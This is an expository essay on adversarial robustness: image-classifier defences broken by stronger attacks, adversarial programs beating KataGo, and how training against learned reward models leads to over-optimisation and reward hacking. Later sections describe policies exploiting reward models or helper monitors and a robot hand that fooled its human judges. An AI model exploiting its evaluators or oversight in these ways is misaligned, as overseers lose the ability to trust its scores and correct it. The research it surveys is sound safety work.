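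Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences they tested. In their view, the original researchers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Small changes to a picture then made the network's scores jump, which made the gradient useless for finding attacks. A network of this kind keeps 18.50% accuracy under RobustBench's standard attacks and 7.40% under a more persistent search.

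This pattern arises because an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does, and nobody can try every method. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. Proofs avoid this problem, but networks designed to allow them have been less accurate. One such network on the RobustBench list labels only 44.73% of test photographs correctly when nobody attacks it, and its guarantee covers 32.24% of the test photographs.

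Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both re-tests, later described the decade in a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He demonstrated an attack on a defence that a top computer security conference had published that year. The network classified 92% of ordinary photographs correctly. When he ran the attack supplied with the defence, accuracy on a sample rose to 100%, although the attack was supposed to cause errors. He then changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%. He offered this as a single anecdote. His larger complaint was that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress", even though image defences are easier to test than almost anything else in computer security. Testers can compute a gradient that leads to a network's errors, but they can't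 do the same for bugs in ordinary software.

The cycle continued after that decade. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence based partly on biological vision. It shows the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the answers of several internal layers. It needed no adversarial training. When an attacker altered a blank image to make the network classify it as a cat, visible cat-like features appeared, an effect previously seen mostly in robust networks.

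Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the defence's published code on 100 photographs from each of two datasets. Under standard attacks, the defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues built perturbations against a simpler version, which combined the layers with a plain average, and used them to attack the real one. They also averaged over the random noise and searched for longer. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Perturbations that look meaningful to humans therefore did not prove that the defence was robust.

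An earlier version of the attackers' evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug. The figures above are corrected and still show a large drop.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training is the main method that has kept a good part of its claimed robustness under repeated attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had altered each training picture with a single gradient step. Madry and colleagues set out to train against the worst permitted perturbation:

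choose weights θ to minimise the average, over pictures x with labels y, of max J(x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

J is the loss. Nobody can find the exact maximum, so they approximated it with many small gradient steps, pulling the perturbation back whenever it exceeded the limit. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for this method in 2018, and RobustBench's later, stronger attacks give 44.04%. That drop of three points is small compared with the collapses described above.

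The table gives the best robust accuracy on RobustBench at several dates, all on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, together with the starting point.

| Date of publication | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (comparison) | No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Madry's method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
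| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020, but by less than 8 over the next four years. Carlini said the early trend had made him optimistic, because extrapolating it gave roughly 90% by the time of his talk.

In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the newest entry dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, still ranks the 73.71% network first. Researchers have to submit their networks to the leaderboard, so the lack of newer entries may be partly because they moved to other problems. Still, the leaderboard has no better result that has stood up to testing.

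MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, seemed to set a record by raising the best network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack later cut the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. The same happened when MeanSparse was added to the 2023 network in the table, where the stronger attack cut accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%. Bunzel's July 2026 survey still gives 75.28%.

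Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with undefended ones. The ten most robust average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered photographs, against 99.5% for the best undefended network, so they make more than twelve times as many errors. Part of this difference comes from the choice of network rather than the training. When Bunzel matched each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap across the whole list shrank from 12.0 percentage points to 7.6. More than half of the defended networks had no exact match, so he used a related design for those.

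CIFAR-10 is also an easy case, with ten classes and tiny pictures. The 38 defended networks for CIFAR-100 average 32% accuracy under the same attacks, and the 30 for ImageNet average 47% against perturbations only half as large. Many of these networks are old or small, so the averages understate what the best ones can do.

### What more computing power would buy

Larger networks and more data improved many other abilities of AI systems, and they might yet do the same for robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic photographs of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss:

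L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants the group estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is what remains when both are unlimited. In the full version, E also depends on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The formula helped with network design by indicating that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computing budget, beat it by almost one percentage point. With a bigger budget, the result rose to 73.71%, the record in the table.

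The long-range predictions were less encouraging, because robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. The record network had needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion. It may well be wrong, and it covers only one family of networks and one training method. Still, it makes it unlikely that anyone will solve the problem by scaling up this method.

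The same study estimated human accuracy under attack. Attacks had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team labelled those altered photographs and got about 64% right on average. If people would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 that the network got right, human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team examined the pictures that people got wrong and judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. This means that nobody can score 100% on the standard test. In some of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a fairly convincing picture of something else. A horse, for example, might now look like another animal to both people and the network. This agrees with what Gaziv and colleagues found about perturbations from adversarially trained networks.

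Invalid pictures explain little of the gap between the network and people. Removing them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Both human figures are uncertain. The judges were three researchers who knew the project, and their answers, along with GPT-4's, were used to decide which pictures were valid, which favours the human score. The perturbations were also designed to fool the network rather than the judges.

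### Weak from the start

Progress may have been slow partly because networks are vulnerable by default, and training has to remove that vulnerability. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this kind for convolutional networks, the design behind most of the classifiers discussed so far. Their result covers untrained networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by whether the output is positive or negative.

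The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. For a given input, the size of the output is at most some constant a. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C. And the gradient hardly varies nearby: anywhere within a distance of 2a/C, it differs from the starting gradient by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Someone who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least

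(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative, and by the same argument a negative output becomes positive. Daniely and Mehalel also show that a single large gradient step is enough.

The perturbation is small relative to the input because the distance does not grow with the input's size. If a = C = 1, invented values, the distance is 2. If every one of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture is near 1 or −1, the picture has a length of about 388, and the perturbation is about 0.5% of that. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 numbers, it would be nearly 4%. Larger pictures make the problem worse, as the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues implied. The third fact is in effect a proved version of that account, though only for untrained networks.

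"Most" in the title refers to most random choices of weights, not most networks in use. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth form of the step that removes negative sums, which excludes the most common form. Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to that form. The theorem does not explain why trained networks fail, because training changes the weights a great deal, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients of trained networks vary considerably along the way to an adversarial example.

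An untrained network has learned no concepts, yet it is as easy to fool as a trained one. The existence of adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence of which concept a network has learned, and the relabelling experiment remains the better evidence for step 2.

### Models that connect pictures with text

Most of this record concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Newer systems learn from enormous, varied collections of pictures and text, but evidence from older models of this kind suggests that the variety does not remove the weakness. The static that Salvatore and colleagues matched to captions in CLIP scored at least 0.6 on its similarity measure, about twice what a real photograph of a cat scores with a simple caption. Zhang and colleagues rejected Fort's technique as a defence but accepted that it could produce altered pictures that mislead GPT-4, to which Fort had no inside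 access.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which labelled 44% of the 2,629 difficult pictures correctly, compared with about 64% for the three people. This result doesn't measure GPT-4's own weaknesses, because the attack had targeted a small CIFAR-10 network and some of the pictures no longer had a good answer. None of these studies tested an image-and-text model released in 2025 or 2026, so they don't show how much harder the newest models are to fool. Language models have a comparable weakness to deliberately chosen inputs, and Schwinn and colleagues warn that defences for these models risk the same cycle of confident claims and later refutations.

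### Programs that play Go

A similar weakness exists outside image classification, in systems that play games far better than people. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human player.

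The adversarial program that beat KataGo played Go poorly, and human amateurs could beat it easily. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the group. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, much as adversarial images transfer between networks, and strong human players could learn it and win without a computer's help.

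The attack on KataGo resembles adversarial images in exposing a gap between typical and worst-case performance. KataGo had improved by playing against itself and had rarely or never met the kind of positions the attack created, so its mistakes in them went uncorrected. Unlike an invisible change to a photograph, the attack used only legal moves on a board both players could see, and an expert watching could see what was happening. The attacker also had less freedom than someone who can set each pixel, because it could influence KataGo only through its moves.

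In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences. The first, adopted by KataGo's developers, was to train the program on hand-made examples of the ring positions. The second was to run repeated rounds in which a new attacker trained against the program and the program then trained against the attacker. The third was to replace the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these defences worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91% of games against the program trained on hand-made examples and around four in five against the other two. Many of the new attacks were variants of the ring strategy, so the retrained programs had learned to handle particular versions of it but not surrounded groups in general.

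Go is a favourable case for a defender because the rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and systems already normally train by playing against an opponent. The weakness persisted despite these advantages, and at a level of skill no image classifier has reached, so the result supports step 3 more strongly than another image experiment would.

### Images as a small version of alignment

Fort sees his work on image defences as practice for the larger problem of conveying human values to a machine. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he compares this with teaching a machine to recognise objects from labelled pictures. The trained machine agrees with people on almost every picture they try, including new and noisy ones, but still differs from them on inputs that would hardly ever arise by chance. Fort expects similar hidden disagreements about values, which tests on a fixed set of examples will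 miss. He thinks researchers should solve the problem for pictures first, since pictures have clear right answers and well-established tests, and he takes their failure so far as a bad sign for conveying values. Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, write that good behaviour over the whole range of possible pictures and texts may be even harder to achieve.

Fort also objects that adversarial training corrects mistakes one at a time, when there are too many to cover. The leaderboard results only partly support this objection. Robust networks resist new attacks on test photographs they never saw in training, so they have learned something more general than a list of corrections. But this learning has taken a lot of resources, and progress has slowed.

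Carlini draws nearly the opposite advice from the same history. He told the alignment researchers to choose problems where the adversarial-example problem is not a special case, because "if it is, you're going to lose". He also thinks a false claim of success could last much longer in alignment, because nobody has a formula for whether a system has behaved as its designers wanted. An image defence can be tested by checking whether the label stays right, and he says he can tell within two days whether a new one works.

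They disagree about whether a system's designers can avoid the worst case. Carlini concedes that his field may have made its task too hard by letting the attacker know everything and change any pixel. He defends worst-case testing by arguing that if a determined attacker cannot cause a failure, chance will not cause it either. But an attacker may be able to cause failures that chance does not. An undefended classifier fails against almost every perturbation chosen to fool it and still handles ordinary photographs very well, because nobody chose those photographs to expose its errors.

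## How searching for high scores exposes errors in a learned goal

Training a system to earn a high score from another network can expose that network's errors, because the training keeps whatever raises the score, including behaviour the network mistakenly scores too highly. Steps 4 and 5 of the argument rest on this. Step 4 holds that a goal learned from examples has errors like a classifier's, and step 5 that a search for high scores will find them without any attacker. Researchers had trained simpler systems on human feedback for years before one group scaled the method up to deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour in 2017. Developers now commonly train language models to score highly on a learned goal of this kind.

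### How a network learns what people prefer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them a reward formula. Their method uses two networks. The policy chooses the actions. The learned reward model scores what the policy does, and the policy's weights change to raise that score. To train the reward model, people watched pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the reward model gives to the two clips, its prediction is:

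probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With scores of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 88%. The loss is −ln(0.88), or about 0.13, if the person preferred clip 1, and about 2.13 if they preferred clip 2. Training changes the reward model's weights to lower this loss over all the recorded choices.

Image classifiers and reward models are trained in nearly the same way. Both turn scores into probabilities with the same formula and usually minimise the same loss, so a reward model is in effect a classifier with two labels, "clip 1 is better" and "clip 2 is better". Training therefore pushes both to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people care about the pattern. If the better clips in the training data also tend to have some irrelevant feature, the reward model may raise its score for that feature. This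 is the best argument for step 4, and it applies whether the network has learned the wrong concept or only makes rare mistakes.

Errors in a reward model can also do more damage than errors in a classifier. A classifier's user needs only the winning label, so a score that is far too high for the right label does no harm. But a policy trains on the size of the reward model's score, and the formula above sets no upper limit on that score because it depends only on the difference between two scores.

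### Training as the attacker

Someone who attacks a classifier and a program that trains a policy solve similar problems. Let l be the wrong label that the attacker wants, and r̂ the reward model's score:

attacker: choose δ to maximise the score of label l for x + δ, where no entry of δ exceeds ε

policy training: choose weights θ to maximise the average of r̂(y) over the behaviours y that the policy produces

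In both cases, the scoring network stays fixed during a search for inputs that it scores highly. Policy training has no ε, so unless the designers add such a limit, nothing keeps the behaviour close to an example that a person has judged.

Christiano and colleagues saw the result when they tried collecting all the judgements at the start of training. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so that rallies went on and on. The reward model had learned from clips of early play and captured only part of the true goal. The policy then moved on to kinds of play that the clips did not cover. Nobody attacked the system, so this is direct evidence for step 5. (The preferences in this test came from the game's real score, not from people, which rules out human error as the cause.)

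The main results of the same work were much more encouraging. When judgements were collected throughout training, 700 comparisons were enough for policies controlling simulated robots to nearly match those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons they did slightly better than those policies, possibly because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A learned goal can therefore contain errors and still work well when the search is limited.

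OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced this research, describes a better-known failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The camera angle fooled the human judges, and the reward model predicted their verdicts correctly, though people often cite this as a case of a fooled reward model. Even a perfectly accurate model of the judges would therefore not have been enough. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that helped the judges estimate depth. The failure supports Wei Dai's worry about errors in human judgement more than it supports step 4.

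### Rare errors in a large search

How much an error matters depends on how many options the system searches. Suppose that a system draws plans at random from some source and a reward model rates them. Assume that 1 plan in 100,000 is bad but gets a higher rating than every good plan, that the reward model makes no other mistakes, and that the draws are independent. If the system takes the highest-rated of N plans, it picks a bad one whenever there is at least one among them, so the probability is:

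1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ᴺ

| Plans considered | Chance of a bad plan if the system takes the highest-rated | Chance if it picks at random from the top-rated 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | (too few plans) |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and it would get a perfect score on 99% of tests that used 1,000 random plans. The system never picks bad plans that the reward model rates too low, or good plans that it underrates slightly, so those errors would make no difference. Most errors don't affect the search, which picks out the ones that make a plan look better than it is.

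The result depends heavily on the assumption that the bad plans outrank all the good ones. Suppose instead that the rating equals the plan's true quality plus random noise, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case, with all averages set to zero:

expected true quality = rating × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

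When true quality and rating error have equal variances, on average half of a plan's rating advantage over a typical plan is real. The highest-rated of 10 plans is then on average about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the highest-rated of a million is about 3.4 standard deviations better. With perfect ratings, the highest-rated of a million would be 4.9 standard deviations better. Noise therefore reduces the gain from searching, but a larger search still finds better plans on average.

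So the danger depends on whether a reward model's errors resemble mild noise or rare, extreme overratings. Adversarial examples show that networks can make extreme errors, as when a digit classifier labelled static as a digit with 99.99% confidence. They do not show how often a policy would produce inputs that cause such errors. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real rate for any important goal.

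Jessica Taylor, whose MIRI talk used the panda picture, had proposed a remedy for this problem in 2015, a system she called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top-rated fraction q. In the table, q is 1%. The system keeps 10,000 of a million plans, and about 10 of those are bad, so it picks a bad one about 0.1% of the time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives a general guarantee that the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 1% is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. This is because selecting from the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

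The guarantee holds only if the base distribution is safe, and it covers one choice at a time. A 0.1% risk of a bad plan, repeated over 1,000 independent choices, gives a 63% chance of at least one bad plan. Taylor showed that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for a more general version of the same result. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. They acknowledge that most reported cases of reward hacking have been harmless. Their conclusion depends on whether their conditions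 describe real systems, just as the result in the table depends on the bad plans it includes.

### What over-optimisation looks like

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy's score rises. Human judgements are too expensive for this, so they replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers written by a language model. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold model.

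They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method moves the system from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is:

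KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, and measuring the gain in gold score from the starting point, they found that these curves fit well:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·ln d)

The constant α describes how well the small reward model guides the early improvement, and β describes how quickly its guidance gets worse. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, and answers would be no better than at the start by d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. The other curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), a little over a third of the way to the point where all the gain is lost. Past the peak,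 the learned score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called over-optimisation.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing all the results. Larger reward models had a lower β, and more training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

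Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mostly to answers that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping, as they had seen in other experiments. Random noise alone could not produce the fall, because under the noise formula true quality always rises with the score.

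One result counts against a simple reading of step 5. A policy with 6 billion weights over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. True quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the learned and gold scores was nearly the same. If more capable systems were always better at finding errors, the larger policy should have peaked sooner. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and both policies were far weaker than today's systems. They also warned that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

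Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. Leaving out the separate model therefore does not remove the problem, probably because the policy still learns an implicit score from the same limited choices.

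Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. They derived an upper limit on the gain for a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Moving further from the starting point helps only until K reaches about ln(pM). Beyond that, there is too little data to tell which of the remaining answers are better. Extra data helps slowly because the limit on improvement grows with the square root of a logarithm. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

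The group tested this with a judge with 70 billion weights and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The highest true quality they could reach grew with M in roughly the predicted way. In the noise-free tests, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments establish that returns diminish, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

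Their theory also helps explain why over-optimisation happens. In the simplified setting, the ideal reward model gives every answer its expected quality given the data, so an answer the data gives no information about gets the average score. Optimising against this reward model brings diminishing gains but never lowers quality on average. The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a reward model that gives unfamiliar answers high scores without good reason. Image classifiers make the same mistake when they label static as an object with high confidence.

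None of these experiments shows how bad the outcome of a flawed goal could be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), also by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, separates poor outcomes from catastrophic ones using two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the system, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second is usually far lower, because past human effort has put the world into a state that suits people. A catastrophic system undoes the benefits of that effort. Over-optimised answers, such as ones that are too long, are worse than before but nowhere near catastrophic in this sense.

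### Where a policy differs from someone who edits pixels

The comparison with adversarial examples is loose in several ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

An attacker with full access to a classifier can follow its gradient and set every pixel, while a policy can affect its reward model's score only through what it does or writes. A language model, for example, must choose whole words or pieces of words. Standard reinforcement learning also doesn't use the reward model's gradient. It uses only the scores of behaviours the policy has tried, so the policy must come across an error before training can exploit it. Perturbations that random noise almost never produces are therefore much harder for a policy to find than for an attacker.

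A policy also has to do well on average across many situations. A perturbation that fools a network on one photograph is useless on the next, but a habit such as writing long answers raises the score everywhere. Training should therefore find broad, repeatable errors first, such as the over-long answers that Gao and colleagues saw.

In another respect, the policy has more freedom than the attacker in the panda experiment, who had to keep the photograph looking the same to a person for the classifier's new answer to count as a mistake. The policy can change its behaviour by any amount, and people may be able to see that the result is bad. The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved are therefore a closer parallel to over-optimisation, since their search had no original picture to preserve either.

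That weakens one part of the original inference, because a policy will seldom be able to use errors as close to ordinary inputs as those in the panda example. But it strengthens another part. Step 5 requires only errors that the search can reach, whether or not they are close or invisible, and the experiments on learned rewards show that even weak policies reach some.

### Robustness as part of alignment

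Some researchers concluded that protecting networks from adversarial inputs is part of making AI systems pursue the right goals, even if nobody ever attacks them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) compared a learned goal to a student's grade average, which some students raise by taking easier courses. It argued that networks that stand in for human goals must become more robust to optimisers, and therefore more adversarially robust. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) went further and claimed that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise. It also dropped the usual limit on the size of a perturbation, since an optimiser could exploit visible errors too.

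This broader definition fits how policies behave, but it makes the task much harder than the one image researchers have been working on. They can reuse the original photograph's label after a small perturbation, whereas somebody has to work out whether an unfamiliar plan is good. The plans on which a reward model fails may also be the hardest for people to judge.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applied the argument to the main proposals for aligning advanced AI. FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation whose staff took part in the attacks on KataGo. Its researchers noted that most proposals use a helper model to train or check the main system, and that a proposal fails if the main system can exploit its helper. They then rated each approach by their own judgement:

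| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge other AI systems, for example by debating | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
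| Tools that only inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings follow mainly from what training rewards. When the helper's score is the training signal, training partly rewards exploiting the helper. An imitator is rewarded for matching its examples, so the nearest equivalent is copying them too closely, which does little harm, but imitation reaches roughly human ability at best. Even a tool used only for inspection comes under some pressure if the developers stop or change a training run because of its results.

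FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever will. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are guesses, but they led the researchers to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper system has weaknesses. They worried less about a main system that is easy to fool, provided it has the right goals, because it might be able to repair its own weaknesses.

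Using one automated system to guard another may only move the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that approximate safety goals will almost certainly be open to reward hacking, especially if developers rely on automated oversight, because an automated defence can exploit its own objective or be exploited by the system it monitors.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) may give the best short statement of the connection between perception and goals. A function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs is not safe to use for guiding an enormous search, because the search will end at highly unnatural inputs. Davis grants the optimists that learned models seem less likely to leave out one essential human value, as early writers on AI risk feared programmers would. Programs that generate pictures of faces, for example, do not forget the nostrils. However, those programs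 produce typical faces. Searching for the picture that a network scores most highly as a face is a different operation, and the bred images show what it can produce.

Davis traces the disagreement to an exchange in 2018 between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep odd errors, which he called squiggles, that a powerful intelligence could find. He wrote that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power" in realistic amounts. Christiano guessed that getting all perturbed pictures right takes a larger network and more data than getting most pictures right, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

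Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's side because of the wormhole experiments, in which changes that fooled a robust network also changed what people saw. The estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues, published the same year, is less favourable to Christiano. Larger networks and more data helped, as he predicted, but the computing power needed to approach human robustness was far out of reach. This result comes close to Yudkowsky's claim, at least for the present method. A commenter on Davis's essay added that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do, and that a very capable system searching through possible futures has no such limit.

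### Staying close to a starting point

A simpler defence is to limit the search. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far, in KL divergence, from the language model it started as. Best-of-n with a small n does something similar. Gao and colleagues' results support limiting the search, since true quality improved up to a certain distance and declined only after it. But they found that true quality at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on the settings.

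Choosing where to stop requires some knowledge of the true goal. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model, but with real people someone must keep paying for judgements. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule needs no gold model, but they have tested it only with a model as the judge.

A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than it looks, because it restricts only an average. The quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution, and picks a bad plan 0.1% of the time in the example above. If the bad plans have ratings far above everything else, a system that maximises its expected rating under the same limit of 4.6 picks a bad plan about 46% of the time. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point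 that a system that maximises a rating minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on one action, and nothing limits how bad that action is.

According to the same post, quantilizing is the best policy when the written goal leaves something out, the omission can only make things worse, and the people who supplied the examples rarely made that kind of mistake. If an omitted effect could be enormously good or enormously bad, only pure imitation comes with a guarantee. If losses are limited, the system may as well maximise. The post leaves open whether any important real task meets the conditions for quantilizing. A more recent approach, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the policy to do well under a range of possible true rewards that correlate with the learned one, which is equivalent to adding a penalty to the usual objective.

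All these methods trade ability for safety. A system that stays near human behaviour will not find bizarre plans that its reward model overrates, or excellent plans that no person would have thought of.

### Fresh judgements during training

People can also correct the reward model while the policy is learning. The endless Pong rallies show the problem with freezing a learned reward in advance, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested. When Christiano and colleagues collected judgements throughout training, people judged the policy's current behaviour, including any that exploited the reward model. This is in effect adversarial training with the policy as the attacker. According to DeepMind (2017), whose researchers co-wrote the work, a person had to review only about 0.1% of the behaviour.

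Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the total distance d is divided among k rounds, each with a new reward model, the gain becomes:

gain = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak moves k times further out and rises k times higher. Ten rounds would give ten times the improvement, but the researchers say that the formula must break down beyond some number of rounds. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, although judging the answers may become harder as the policy improves. The extra rounds also reduce only the errors that come from unfamiliar answers, not the ordinary noise in the reward model, which the constant α reflects.

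New human judgements help only if people can keep up with the system and tell what is wrong. FAR.AI's researchers warn that a system may exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick them. The robot hand tricked its judges in 2017 without any skill at deception. More judgements from the same camera angle would have strengthened the error, and the researchers training the robot fixed it only because someone noticed what the judges were missing.

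### Systems that do not search for the highest rating

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes a common assumption in this debate, that a capable system will look for whatever its evaluator rates highest. He argues that reward changes a network's weights during training, and that the trained network need not aim for high reward. Similarly, a person who cares about his children does not search every conceivable plan for the one that would seem most caring to him. If he did, he might well find one that exploited a flaw in his own judgement. He thinks of a few sensible things to do and does one of them, so his judgement can have many flaws that never matter.

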